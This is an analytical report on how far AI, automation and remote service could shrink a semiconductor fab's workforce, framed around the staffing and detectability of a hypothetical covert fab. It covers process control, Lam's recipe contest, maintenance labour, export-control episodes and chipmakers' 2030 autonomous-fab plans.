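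Some operators knew far more about the equipment. The Japanese fab had a "key man" for each machine on every shift, an operator with three to twelve months of special training. A manager told Appleyard that several suppliers thought these operators knew the suppliers' equipment better than any others they had met. Overhead vehicles bring wafers to the tool, but they do not replace the knowledge needed to keep it running.

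With automated wafer transport, the model fab has about 90 fewer people who could reveal that it exists, but just as many who could say what it makes. The fab still needs people to do the work of IBM's route-build team and systems integrators, and they would be among its 30 integration engineers and 25 automation staff.

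## How much of the engineers' work can AI process control do?

Overhead vehicles don't replace the model fab's process, yield and integration engineers, who are the people best placed to say what it makes. These engineers spend much of their day on routine checks, such as reading measurements, noticing that a tool has drifted and changing a recipe to bring it back. Software began to take over this work decades ago and now does most of the arithmetic, but it has made less progress in interpreting unusual results.

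### Watching the process

Statistical process control is the oldest of these methods. An engineer measures the same thing on many wafers, such as the thickness of a film, and sets limits on either side of the average, usually three standard deviations away. If the process is stable and its variation follows a bell curve, only 0.27% of readings fall outside the limits by chance, so a reading beyond them probably means something has changed. Engineers and operators once plotted the readings themselves, but software now plots every reading and puts the lot on hold when one falls outside the limits. The engineer still chooses what to measure, sets the limits and decides what happens to the lot.

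Setting limits takes judgement because a fab has so many of them. *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* (Hu, Marandi and Modarres, 2026) studies a logic fab of roughly the 40-nanometre generation with more than 3,200 monitoring channels. If every channel gave one reading per lot, limits at three standard deviations would raise eight or nine false alarms per lot, or nearly 60 a day at the model fab's 200 lots a month. Engineers can widen the limits to get fewer alarms, but then they miss small faults.

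Fault detection software monitors the tool instead of the wafer, using sensors that report pressure, temperature, gas flow, power and much else while the tool runs. If each of the model fab's 250 tools reported 250 signals once a second, the fab would collect 5.4 billion readings a day. Before this software existed, engineers often learned of a fault from a bad wafer and then searched the tool's logs for the moment it began. The software compares each wafer's readings with those from good wafers and can stop the tool before the next one goes in. Engineers now choose the signals, adjust the thresholds and separate real faults from false ones. In the fab that Hu and colleagues studied, separating real faults from false ones took 72 minutes per event.

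### Predicting measurements and correcting recipes

Measuring a wafer takes time on an expensive tool, so fabs measure only a sample. The sample is about 1% of wafers in steps that use extreme-ultraviolet lithography, according to an executive of the Korean software firm SemiAI quoted in ZDNet Korea's *세미에이아이, AI 포토 공정 수율 최적화 기술 선봬* (2026). At that rate, the model fab would measure 50 wafers a month at each such step.

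Virtual metrology fills the gap by predicting a measurement from sensor data. In its simplest form, an engineer takes the wafers that the fab did measure and fits an equation such as

depth = c₀ + c₁ × power + c₂ × pressure + c₃ × time

The software then uses the equation to estimate the depth on every other wafer. Newer versions replace the equation with a neural network. *Wafer-Level Etch Spatial Profiling for Process Monitoring from Time-Series with Time-LLM* (2026), for example, adapts a language model to predict etch depth at 89 points on a wafer, using a set of etching data from Bosch. Engineers used to pick sample wafers and wait for the measurements before judging a tool. Virtual metrology gives them an estimate for every wafer, but they must keep checking the model against real measurements. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*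 (2026) lists the main difficulties as a shortage of measured wafers to learn from, slow drift in the process, and the need for models to work across different tools and conditions.

Run-to-run control uses measurements, real or predicted, to adjust the recipe. Suppose that an etcher removes more material the longer it runs. The software treats the result y as a straight line in the etch time x:

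y = b·x + a

Here b is the etch rate and a is an offset that stands for whatever makes this tool differ from the ideal. After each lot, the software updates the offset and works out the next etch time:

a(new) = λ(y − b·x) + (1 − λ)·a(old)

x(next) = (target − a(new))/b

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the software reacts to the latest result. For example, suppose the target is 200 nanometres, the etch rate is 2 nanometres a second, the initial offset is 0 and λ = 0.4. The first lot etches for 100 seconds and comes out at 194 nanometres. The new offset is 0.4 × (194 − 200) = −2.4, so the next lot etches for (200 + 2.4)/2 = 101.2 seconds. If the tool has not changed again, the result is 196.4 nanometres. Each lot's error is then 60% of the previous lot's, so the fifth lot is within 1 nanometre of the target.

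With λ = 1 the software would correct the whole error at once by setting 103 seconds. But if the tool was fine and the 194 came from a faulty measurement, the next lot would come out at 206 nanometres, compared with 202.4 at λ = 0.4. A lower λ is slower to correct real changes, however. If the tool drifts by 0.5 nanometres with every lot, a controller with λ = 0.4 settles at a constant 1.25 nanometres off target, because it corrects only part of the error after each lot.

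An engineer used to make such corrections by hand when a chart showed a trend. The software makes them after every lot, and the engineer chooses b, λ and the largest change it can make on its own. In *AI in the Semiconductor Industry*, Hutcheson (2025) credits the chipmaker AMD with the first control of this kind across a whole fab, in Austin, Texas. Feedback between tools improved yields there in the 1990s and early 2000s. AMD's head of manufacturing kept computers out of another fab, which Hutcheson calls a perfect test. AMD soon closed its Silicon Valley fabs because Austin was making more than all of them together. The fabs probably differed in other ways, so the software may not explain the whole difference.

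### Sorting defects and tracing their cause

Inspection tools find particles, scratches and broken lines, and electrical tests show which chips on a wafer fail. The failures often form a recognisable pattern on a wafer map, such as a ring, a scratch or a cluster near the edge. Engineers used to sort the images and maps by eye, but software now does this well when the pattern is familiar. *OmniVinci* (2025), a general model for several kinds of media that its developers also trained on wafer maps, correctly classified 98.1% of a standard set of maps, compared with 97.6% for an earlier model trained for the same task.

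Micron, an American memory maker, already uses machine learning to classify defects on working production lines. *Chipmakers turn to AI to speed design, verification and defect detection* (Kumar, 2026) quotes Shisheer Kotha, a Micron manager, as saying that the system catches both new and known patterns, though he gave no error rates. Engineers still have to name a new pattern and find its cause.

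*WaferSAGE* (2026) describes a language model that also suggests which type of equipment caused the pattern. The scoring guide lists terms that each answer must include and terms that suggest an invented cause. The guide is based on a written analysis of the map, so a high score means that the answer agrees with that analysis, and the scoring does not require anyone to inspect the equipment.

Yield analysis combines defect data, test results and the history of each lot. Suppose that 20 of the model fab's 200 lots in a month have low yield, and that four etchers share one step equally. If none of them is at fault, about five of the bad lots should have passed through each. If 17 passed through the same etcher, an engineer would suspect it. Engineers once compiled such comparisons from lot records, one suspect at a time. Software can compare the tools at each of the 800 steps in minutes, but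 some of the patterns it finds will be coincidences. If it flags any pattern with a 1% probability of arising by chance, 800 comparisons would give about eight false leads even when nothing is wrong. The yield engineer's job moves towards choosing which lead to follow, then cutting open a chip to see whether the damage fits.

### Lam's contest between engineers and algorithms

Finding a recipe is harder than keeping one on target. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of this work algorithms could do. The team, at Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition tools, ran the test as a game in a simulator.

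The task was to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. A player chose a recipe of 11 settings, including pressure, power, gas flows and temperature, and got back six measurements and a picture of the resulting hole. Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and its measurement, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000 for running the tool. The winner was the player who met the targets for all six measurements at the lowest cost. Only about 0.003% of random recipes worked.

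Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. They mostly changed one or two settings at a time, based on a theory about what each change would do. The senior engineers spent roughly half as much as the junior ones for the same progress, and the best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000.

The algorithms started with no knowledge of etching. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the next recipe based on how promising it looks and how uncertain its predicted result is. Kanarik and colleagues ran three versions 100 times each, and only 13 of the 300 runs beat the best engineer. They stopped most losing runs at $105,000 but let one continue, which needed $739,000.

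In the combined approach, an algorithm received the best engineer's early experiments and narrower ranges for the settings, then made every later choice. Handing over too early left the algorithm with too little data, while handing over too late meant the engineer had already spent money on slow final adjustments that the algorithm did better. With the best algorithm and the best moment for the handover, the median cost fell to $52,000. The engineer's narrower ranges alone raised the odds of a random recipe working to 0.27%, a 90-fold improvement, so a good part of the engineer's expertise was knowing which recipes to ignore.

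The $52,000 covers wafers, measurements and tool time but not salaries, so halving the cost does not mean the engineers' work was halved. Kanarik and colleagues also had to try several handover points to find the best one, which varied with the engineer and the algorithm. The simulator was a simplification too, and *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, a later talk on the study, says it "is not precisely predictive". In Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI and Engineering Expertise in the Fab*, Kanarik said Lam had begun using the approach on real wafers but gave no results.

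The contest is also becoming outdated. Its algorithms used no knowledge of chemistry, while language models have learned a good deal of it from textbooks and papers. A language model might be able to make some of the early choices that only the engineers could make in 2023, and rerunning the contest with one would be a fair test of this.

### What newer AI systems have done

Two years later, Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, reported a much better result for a similar etch. Their small neural network, which is not a language model, found a recipe in five tries, compared with at least 20 for Lam's combined method and 84 for a senior engineer. But they took the figures of 20 and 84 from Lam's study and ran their own test on artificial data made to resemble Lam's recipes. The count of five also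 excludes the data used to train the network beforehand. The recipe etched 2,256 nanometres deep, and the minimum was 2,250, so a slight drift on a real tool could have made it fail.

Tuning numbers is only part of writing a recipe. *VPEvolve* (2026) covers recipes for correcting photomasks, whose patterns engineers distort to make up for the blurring of light. Ordinary tuning software only adjusts settings listed in advance, but engineers often add a new rule when they find a new weak spot. *VPEvolve* therefore gives a language model the process manuals and an analysis of the chip's layout, and lets it edit the recipe itself. The model tests its edits in commercial mask-correction software, which is quicker than making wafers but can't reveal errors in the software's model of the physics.

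Hu and colleagues offer the best evidence on finding the cause of a fault, because they used records from a working fab. Their data covered 117 production lots over six months, and engineers had already confirmed the cause in each case. They compared the fab's existing statistical and fault detection workflow, a language model that could search past records, and a system that combined a language model with a map of causes and effects.

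| Measure | Existing workflow | Language model alone | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours from fault to detection | 7.4 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Hours from fault to its cause | 15.2 | 8.9 | 4.7 |
| Share of decisions with traceable evidence | 18% | 42% | 96% |

The model fab sends about seven wafers an hour through each step. If they all went through one faulty tool, it would process about 50 wafers in 7.4 hours and about eight in 1.2 hours. The combined system also cut the time engineers spent sorting out an event from 72 minutes to 18. If the model fab had 20 such events a day, that would save 18 hours of work a day, or fewer than four full-time jobs.

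The paper's results call for some caution. One of its three authors works for DML Inc., which shares its name with the method (dynamic master logic). The 117 lots are less than a month's output at the model fab. The paper describes one case in which engineers acted on a warning and avoided an estimated yield loss of about 10%, but its main comparison comes from past records. It also lists obstacles to wider use, including process drift and old factory software that connects poorly with new systems.

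Other projects help engineers examine failed chips. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes a language model that chooses which databases, search tools and image classifiers to consult, then writes an answer. *SemiFA* (2026) adds messages from the chipmaking equipment, which academic work has mostly lacked, according to the paper, probably because fabs keep them secret. Both systems automate gathering information and writing the answer, but neither can prepare a chip or put it under a microscope.

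AI agents have reached working fabs, but the clearest example is in the utilities. Intel uses them to monitor ultrapure water and other supplies, and reports 30% faster detection of anomalies, 15 to 20% less work for technicians and more than 120,000 hours of labour saved a year. SEMI (2026) describes the same figures as projections. Even if they are right, 120,000 hours is about 65 full-time jobs across a global company. Seeq supplies the software, and its *Modernizing Facility Operations with Condition Based Maintenance and Agent Q* states that the agents cannot control equipment directly or change existing work orders. They draft new orders, and qualified staff make the critical decisions.

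### Does the software replace expertise?

Hutcheson wrote in June 2025 that it was hard to find anyone replacing engineers with AI. More than a year later, Shiely argued in *Manufacturing Intelligence* that AI coordinates existing tools and leaves engineers to decide which results to trust. Shiely works for Siemens, which sells software to those engineers and has a reason to reassure them. Looking at the jobs themselves is a better test, since how much of the work AI can do differs between a process that has run for years and a new one.

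In a mature process, most of the work repeats. The fab has thousands of good wafers to compare with, the target doesn't change, and most faults have happened before. Run-to-run control handles drift, fault detection catches known failures, and classifiers sort familiar defects. An engineer who once looked after one step could look after several, and most of the savings in engineers' time should come from mature processes. Kanarik and colleagues expected algorithms to also do well at matching one tool to another, because that only requires adjusting a recipe that already works. Each remaining engineer would know the dimensions for more steps, and so have a better idea of the product than someone who had worked on only one.

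A new process has few of these advantages. Engineers typically try only about a hundred recipes for a step because each costs more than $1,000, so software has little data to work with. Simulation can reduce the number of experiments. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Powering Efficiency*, Laura Matz of Merck, a German supplier of chip materials, said initial estimates suggested the company's algorithms could halve the number of wafers needed to test new materials. That would not necessarily reduce the number of people needed, because somebody must still choose the materials, decide on the order of steps and notice when a change that helps one step harms another. Lam's game had a single step and a fixed target, whereas a real integration team often has to decide what the target should be.

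Unfamiliar excursions are the hardest to hand over to AI. Semiconductor Engineering's article on the Lam contest also describes a case at Tokyo Electron (TEL), a Japanese toolmaker, whose engineers found a ring of watermarks on cleaned wafers, with none at the centre or the edge. The engineers suspected that the alcohol used to dry the wafer was absorbing water from the air, so they wrote two equations for the water and alcohol in a droplet a tenth of a millimetre wide. The equations showed that droplets dried more slowly in humid air. At the centre the air was too dry to add much water, and at the edge the droplets evaporated too quickly to leave a mark, so marks formed only in between. TEL solved the problem by changing the airflow.

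Software trained on past faults would have flagged the ring, but it could not have matched it to a cause missing from its records. In the system that Hu and colleagues built, experts define every link in the map of causes, and the language model is instructed not to create new ones. This reduces invented explanations but also rules out a discovery like TEL's. A less restricted model might well have suggested damp alcohol, since the chemistry is in textbooks. Someone would still have had to test the idea on a real tool, and Seeq's *From Insight to Action* advises customers to leave such investigations to experts.

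A fab could run for long periods with little need for its best engineers and then need them urgently. A covert fab, cut off from most outside help, would have to keep them on its staff or call them in when something went wrong. It might need them most in its early years, when nearly every problem would be unfamiliar.

### How much of one fab's knowledge can another use?

Engineers rely on tacit knowledge when they notice that a chart looks wrong in a way no rule would catch. Some of this knowledge can be turned into data. For example, technicians can learn to hear when a pump is failing, and Hutcheson lists software that detects the sounds of a failing tool among AI's successes in fabs. Other tacit knowledge is harder to record. An engineer may rule out thousands of recipes without being able to explain each choice, and records of past experiments contain only the recipes that somebody tried.

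Hu and colleagues tried to write some of this knowledge down. Their software proposes rules from patterns in the data, and engineers approve the ones that make physical sense. A rule might connect low yield with a slow change in one voltage. Another fab could use the idea but would have to reset the numbers. Recipes differ so much between fabs and products that the system recalibrates on 20 good lots for each combination of product, tool and recipe. If one tool did all the work at a step, the model fab would need three days to produce 20 lots. A fab starting 280 wafers a month would need almost two months, and longer if many of its lots were bad.

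With run-to-run control too, the method transfers between machines but the numbers don't. Suppose an engineer copies the earlier rule to a second etcher that removes 1.8 nanometres a second instead of 2. The first lot, etched for 100 seconds, comes out at 180 nanometres instead of 200. The rule still works, but it corrects the error more slowly and takes until the eighth lot to come within 1 nanometre of the target. The copied rule would be useless if the hole had the wrong shape rather than the wrong depth, because no change in etch time would fix that.

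Published research contains even less. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) withholds the actual recipe values for confidentiality, as is common in the field. It also notes that virtual metrology works best in high-volume processes with large datasets, which a small fab would lack. Kotha says that about 80% of the data behind Micron's models comes from inside the company. Even companies with plenty of data struggle to use it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Building the Core Pillars for AI in Semiconductors* (2026) summarises a talk claiming that more than 70% of the industry's AI projects stall, mainly because of scattered data, old systems and a lack of frameworks for running the projects.

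A state that already ran a declared fab with similar tools would therefore start far ahead of one with only textbooks and a capable language model. It could copy the declared fab's recipes, fault records and trained models to the covert fab and use software for much of the retuning. The engineers who built up those files would not need to visit the covert fab, but they would know what kind of process the files described, and the staff who managed the files might know that someone had asked for a copy.

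## Can the machines be maintained without people on site?

Software can trace a fault to a worn part, but a person still has to replace it. The model fab's 125 maintenance technicians are the largest group in the staffing estimate. Together with the 100 equipment engineers, they make up about a third of its 650 employees, not counting the field service engineers sent by tool makers. Their work is mostly opening, cleaning and reassembling machines, so overhead vehicles and process control barely affect it.

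### Servicing one chamber

In an etcher, radio-frequency power turns a thin gas into a plasma, which eats away the exposed film. Some of the removed material sticks to the chamber walls as a polymer, which can contaminate wafers or change how the plasma behaves, according to Nasscom's *Chipmakers Achieve Higher Equipment Availability with WCO*, a post promoting a maintenance service. Deposition chambers have a similar problem because film grows on the walls as well as on the wafer. The tool removes most of the build-up itself by running a cleaning plasma with the chamber shut, but technicians eventually have to open the chamber for a "wet clean".

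A shift engineer first takes the chamber out of production, and the dispatching software sends its lots elsewhere. Two fab technicians then flush out the toxic gases, switch off the power, let the chamber cool and fill it with nitrogen up to room pressure. They lift the lid and swap the worn parts, such as ceramic rings and the perforated faceplate that spreads the gas, for new or refurbished ones. Then they wipe the walls with lint-free cloths dampened with purified water. Farah, writing for Applied Materials' service division, recommends servicing the wafer-handling robot during the same stop if the technicians are replacing the door between the robot and the chamber.

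Once the lid is back on, the technicians pump out the air. To check for leaks, they close the valve to the pump and time how fast the pressure rises. Plasma-Therm's *Chamber Cleaning* advises fabs to measure this rate when the tool is new, as a baseline for later readings. The technicians also check the gas flows and calibrate the power supply. They run a few spare wafers to coat the walls evenly, then test wafers. A process engineer checks the etch rate and particle count against the limits and, if both pass, returns the chamber to production. If not, the technicians may have to open it again.

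Maintenance procedures can fail often. According to the Nasscom post, a typical procedure had about 35 steps in 2000 and has more than 150 now, and failure rates are often as high as 30%. That figure comes from a seller of a remedy, who has a reason to quote a high number, but simple arithmetic makes it believable. If 30% of 150-step jobs fail, and the steps are independent and equally difficult, the chance of failure at each step is 1 − 0.7^(1/150), or about 0.24%, which is about one mistake in every 420 steps. At the same error rate, a 35-step job would fail only 8% of the time.

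The post also puts turnover among these technicians at up to 100% in 18 months. If the model fab lost people that fast, 125 technicians who knew its tools would leave every 18 months. A state running a covert fab would presumably try to keep them.

### Who does the work, and how often

The table below gives a typical division of the work, which varies with the fab's service contracts and the age of its tools.

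| Work | How often | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma cleaning with the chamber shut | every few wafers | the tool, unattended |
| Leak and gas-flow checks | daily to weekly | fab technician |
| Wet clean, new parts and test wafers | about monthly | two fab technicians, or field service engineers under contract |
| Repair of a robot, pump or power supply | when it wears out or fails | fab technician, with a field service engineer for harder cases |
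| Installation or major upgrade | a few times in a tool's life | field service engineers |

The monthly interval for wet cleans is an estimate. Plasma-Therm says a chamber may run plasma for hundreds of hours between wet cleans, and a chamber with its plasma on half the time reaches 360 hours in a month.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the labour. Suppose that 100 of the model fab's 250 tools are etchers and deposition tools with four chambers each, and that a wet clean takes two technicians eight hours. The 400 monthly cleans would need 6,400 hours of work, or about 42 full-time technicians. If 30% failed and the technicians repeated them in full, the fab would need 60, nearly half of its maintenance crew. Better instructions and tools that prevented every failure would reduce the number needed by about 18.

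People from several employers may work on the same tool. NY Creates' *Cleanroom Tool Maintenance*, the procedure for a research complex in Albany, New York, covers service engineers, the staff responsible for each tool, equipment technicians, and gas and chemical suppliers. It applies whenever any of them opens a vacuum system and includes a form.

### Experts on a headset

A field service engineer who cannot solve a problem calls a specialist, who before 2020 often had to fly in. Remote diagnosis replaces the flight by sending the tool's sensor readings to a server, where software compares them with readings from healthy tools of the same type. A specialist in another country studies the results and tells the engineer on site what to check. For a difficult repair, the engineer wears a headset with a camera, and the specialist marks parts on the live picture.

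The pandemic forced tool makers to rely on remote support. Applied Materials reports that support travel fell by about 80% in 2020, while the number of tools under its full service contracts rose and its digital tools resolved two and a half times as many difficult cases as before. Travel probably fell partly because some work was postponed. The company also reports that more than 1,000 of its engineers used the video equipment at 28 sites, an average of about 36 per site. Remote support had replaced the visiting specialists, but the tool maker's resident engineers were still on site.

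In one of Applied's examples, a local team in Asia installed an ion implanter, a tool that fires charged atoms into the wafer, although nobody on the team had worked on that model. Specialists abroad guided them through tuning the ion source and aligning the beam. In another case, Applied matched an etcher in Asia to its twin in North America and saved 17 days, but 14 of those were quarantine, so without quarantine the saving would have been three days of travel. Farah also claims, without naming a customer, that digital tools cut the time needed to calibrate a system from up to two months to a week or two. All of these figures come from Applied, which sells the service.

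ASML had supplied its headset system to more than 60 customers by July 2020, according to Electronics360's *Using augmented reality to install and support semiconductor equipment in the COVID-19 era* (2020). Thomas Weinlandt, who led the work at ASML, said that responding to an unforeseen problem had previously taken at least 24 hours. He also said that "there are certain actions you still can't perform remotely", just as a headset connected to a neurosurgeon would not enable the wearer to operate. Some tool makers remotely guide the fab's own staff instead of a field service engineer. In Accretech's *Remote Service (AGRS)*, the customer wears the smart glasses, and nobody from the tool maker has to be on site.

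Remote support has spread since then, but tool makers are still hiring. Futurum's *Applied Materials Q3 FY 2026* counts more than 37,000 Applied chambers connected to its monitoring software. In the same quarter, Applied added more than 1,500 people in manufacturing and customer support. The figure combines the two groups, and rapid growth in the number of tools could hide a drop in the staff needed for each one.

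### Changing a part before it fails

Predictive maintenance uses the same sensor data to estimate when a part will wear out. In the simplest version, software fits a straight line to a reading that is getting worse:

time left = (limit − current reading) / rate of increase

Suppose a pump's vibration is 2.0 millimetres a second and rising by 0.1 a week, and that pumps of this type usually fail soon after reaching 3.5. The pump has about 15 weeks left, so the fab can order a replacement and fit it during the next wet clean.

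According to a summary of a 2026 SEMI workshop, fab managers spend 40 to 70% of their time on unexpected equipment failures, but an example in Edwards' *Semiconductor Fab recovers more than 1,400 hours of process tool time* suggests that preventing failures would save less labor than this implies. Edwards, which makes vacuum pumps, estimated that one fab lost at least 500 hours of tool time a year to unexpected shutdowns of pumps and exhaust treatment. The estimate covered 75 tools, with six to seven hours of extra maintenance per stop, so each tool stopped about once a year. If two technicians dealt with every stop, preventing them all would save 1,000 hours of work a year, about half of one full-time job. Even the 1,400 hours in the title, if they refer to a single year, are only 0.2% of the time that 75 tools could run. Preventing other kinds of failure would save more labor, but most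 of the benefit is extra output from the tools.

The timing of the work matters more for a very small fab, because in the 285-person fab described earlier, 90 people are there only to fill posts around the clock. Reliable predictions of failures would let the fab move some of their work into the day. It would still need night cover for sudden failures, and because it would have only one tool of many types, a single breakdown could stop the whole line. It would also have few similar tools from which to learn what a failing part looks like.

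### Robots with a technician at the controls

Lam introduced Dextro, a robot arm on a mobile cart, in December 2024. A technician or engineer controls it and changes its attachment for each task (Ali, 2024, *Lam Research's Dextro robot brings 2x precision to semiconductor maintenance*). Tom's Hardware's *Lam Research unveils Dextro, a maintenance robot for fabs* describes it tightening the bolts that seal the vacuum, which people do by hand with a 5% error rate. Dextro can also remove polymer from the chamber walls without disassembling the chamber, so technicians don't have to work in heavy breathing gear. Several advanced fabs were using it, but it worked only with two families of Lam's dielectric etchers, which etch insulating films. Lam planned to extend it to more tools by 2025.

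Lam's figures cover precision and errors, not crew size, and Tom's Hardware notes that the robot does not replace the technicians. By the earlier arithmetic, if a robot did 30 of the 150 steps perfectly and technicians did the rest as before, the failure rate would fall from 30% to about 25%. A much better robot might let one technician do the work of two and prevent every failed clean. If the model fab had such robots for all 400 chambers, the wet cleans would take 21 people instead of 60, a reduction of 6% of the workforce, though someone would also have to maintain the robots.

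### What happened when the engineers left

In October 2022, some Chinese fabs suddenly lost the support of American tool makers. From 12 October, new American rules required a licence before US citizens or permanent residents could provide certain support for chipmaking in China (EY, 2022). Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported that Applied Materials, Lam and KLA, a maker of inspection tools, were pulling staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's most advanced memory chip maker. Support for tools already installed there also stopped, and installation of new ones paused, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Plans Tailored Controls on China*. S&P Global notes that KLA stopped servicing advanced production lines throughout China and that Lam told its American employees not to serve Chinese customers until further notice.

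Stopping installation delayed YMTC's expansion immediately. The effect of missing engineers on its output is much harder to isolate, because the same rules also cut off sales of new tools, as Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* reported. Installed tools don't stop working the day a service contract ends. Local technicians can continue the monthly cleans, but harder repairs and parts shortages cause trouble later.

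Over the longer term, losing American support does not seem to have stopped advanced production in China. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, published in June 2026, describes Chinese fabs known to be making advanced chips even though American tool makers are barred from servicing them. Local staff are presumably maintaining the American tools, perhaps with help from Chinese service firms. This is only a partial test, since ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to service their own lithography, deposition and etching tools in those fabs.

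China still depends on foreign equipment most in lithography. SMIC uses ASML scanners on its 7-nanometre lines, and China has no domestic equivalent for volume production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, also judges that the new Chinese scanners are not yet ready for production. He argues that foreign servicing speeds their progress, presumably because Chinese engineers learn from it. Chinese companies have done better with etchers and deposition tools, which AMEC and Naura both sell.

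A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would go much further than the 2022 rules. It would cut five Chinese chipmakers off from servicing, spare parts and technical support for tools they already own, and would press the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. Analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, expect the bill to make maintaining the existing tools almost impossible and to freeze China's advanced capacity at its current level, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*. Many people also made gloomy forecasts in 2022, but losing every foreign tool maker at once would be much harder to cope with than losing only the American ones.

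### The choice facing a covert fab

China's fabs operate openly, so they can advertise for engineers and keep the Dutch and Japanese service they still have. A covert fab would have to either let an outsider know about its tools or do without outside help.

A service contract with a foreign tool maker would give a secret fab access to specialists with few visits. But the tool maker would learn that the tool was running and, in a difficult case, how the fab was using it. According to Farah, Applied normally puts a server in the fab, and the customer decides who can see the data. However, a specialist needs that data, and often a camera view, to find an unusual fault. Tool makers also usually know where they installed each tool, so a request for help from an unfamiliar site would be a clue even if no intelligence service had access to the connection.

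Without the contract, the state would need its own specialists. In the 285-person fab, adding one person with a tool maker's depth of knowledge for each type of tool would raise the staff to 335. Many of the best candidates would be former field service engineers, whose old colleagues might notice where they had gone. The state could instead rely on domestic tool makers, but their engineers would then know about the fab. Some of those engineers would also service declared fabs, and could recognise a site missing from the official list.

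Inspectors can't count on finding a data link from a covert fab to an outside server. SEMI's workshop summary describes maintenance software that runs on the tools themselves and sends nothing outside. A covert fab using such software would still need people who could open a chamber and get it working again. Tool makers train many of their customers' technicians, so inspectors could use the tool makers' training records to identify local engineers who had learned to service a particular type of tool.

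## How far could a fab's headcount fall by the mid-2030s?

A covert fab built in the mid-2030s could use the automation that commercial fabs had adopted by then. Several chipmakers have set 2030 as the date for fabs they call autonomous or AI-driven. Samsung and SK hynix, the two Korean companies with the most detailed plans, have not announced fabs without people, although news reports often describe the planned fabs that way.

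### What the 2030 targets mean

Tom's Hardware's *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030* reports that Samsung aims to run its fabs without human labour, citing the trade paper DigiTimes, which cited the Korean newspaper ET News. Samsung's own announcement (2026) promises to turn all its manufacturing into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030. AI agents would manage quality control, production and logistics, while robots would operate lines, carry materials and assemble products. The announcement covers all of Samsung's factories, not just its fabs, and sets no staffing target. Financial News' *Samsung Electronics to Transform All Plants into AI Autonomous Factories by 2030* (2026) defines such a factory as one that actively applies AI across all manufacturing processes, a definition that a fab with thousands of employees could meet.

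SK hynix, a memory maker, plans an "autonomous fab" by 2030. Doh Seung-yong, its head of digital transformation, described three parts of the plan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* (2026). AI would help engineers make decisions, overhead vehicles and robots would become more capable, and a digital twin, a virtual copy of the fab, would let engineers test changes without stopping production. Doh said the first part had already cut the time for jobs such as equipment maintenance and defect analysis by more than 50%. That figure is for time per job, not headcount. Cleanroom Technology's *SK Hynix to build AI‑driven autonomous fab by 2030* describes systems that monitor and adjust processes "with minimal human intervention", but this leaves open who would repair the tools.

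The digital twin is at an early stage. SK Telecom, a sister company of SK Hynix, completed a proof of concept in 2025 and plans to put it into commercial use in phases, according to IEEE ComSoc's *SK Telecom applies digital twins to SK Hynix semiconductor fabs*.

The evidence for other companies is thinner. Clubic's *Samsung a trouvé la solution aux grèves dans ses usines de mémoire* (2026) says TSMC and Intel are also aiming for autonomous fabs around 2030, but quotes neither company. It mentions no target for SMIC.

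### What Samsung has done so far

Samsung has made its largest staff cuts in packaging rather than wafer fabrication. Clubic, citing ET News, reports that production staff fell by about 85% on the packaging lines Samsung has converted to run without people. Breakdowns fell by almost 90%, and overall efficiency more than doubled. These are Samsung's own figures and cover only a fraction of its packaging lines.

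Samsung is still preparing to automate more of the work in its fabs. In June 2026 it opened a platform that shares live tool data with about 60 partners, mostly equipment suppliers. Some faults used to require a visit from a supplier's technician because Samsung considered the data too sensitive to leave the fab (Saleem, *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*). In September, Samsung set up a permanent team to develop fab robots. Its first target is probably preventive maintenance, which still depends heavily on engineers (Wang, *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, 2026). The team is still working out where robots would travel and how the fab would store parts for them (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*, 2026).

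Two months later, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were reportedly working on a common charging standard for mobile robots. In *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*, Chen (2026) calls this groundwork for unmanned manufacturing. The standard is a sensible step, but companies that still need to agree on one are unlikely to have unmanned fabs in four years.

A labour dispute at Samsung in spring 2026 gave a rough measure of how much its fabs still depended on staff. According to Clubic, output fell by more than half on the foundry lines, which make chips for other companies, but by only 18% in the more automated memory fabs. Clubic doesn't report how long the stoppage lasted or how many people went on strike, so these figures can't be used to work out how many people each fab needs. A memory fab could lose more output in a longer strike, when monthly cleaning came due. Still, a covert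 fab making one or two products would be closer to a memory fab in its dependence on staff than to a foundry with hundreds of customers.

### Rapidus in Hokkaido

Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, is the best test of how many people a new, highly automated fab needs. It plans to make 2-nanometre chips at Chitose, in northern Japan. TrendForce's *Rapidus to Fully Automate 2nm Fab* (2024) reports the company's claim that robots and AI will cut delivery times to a third of its competitors'. *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*, the official plan from Japan's industry ministry (METI), also gives speed as the reason for the design. Every step will process wafers one at a time instead of in batches, and a new transport system will carry them between tools. Futurum's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* describes a ceiling grid that replaces the usual track and gives each wafer its own route.

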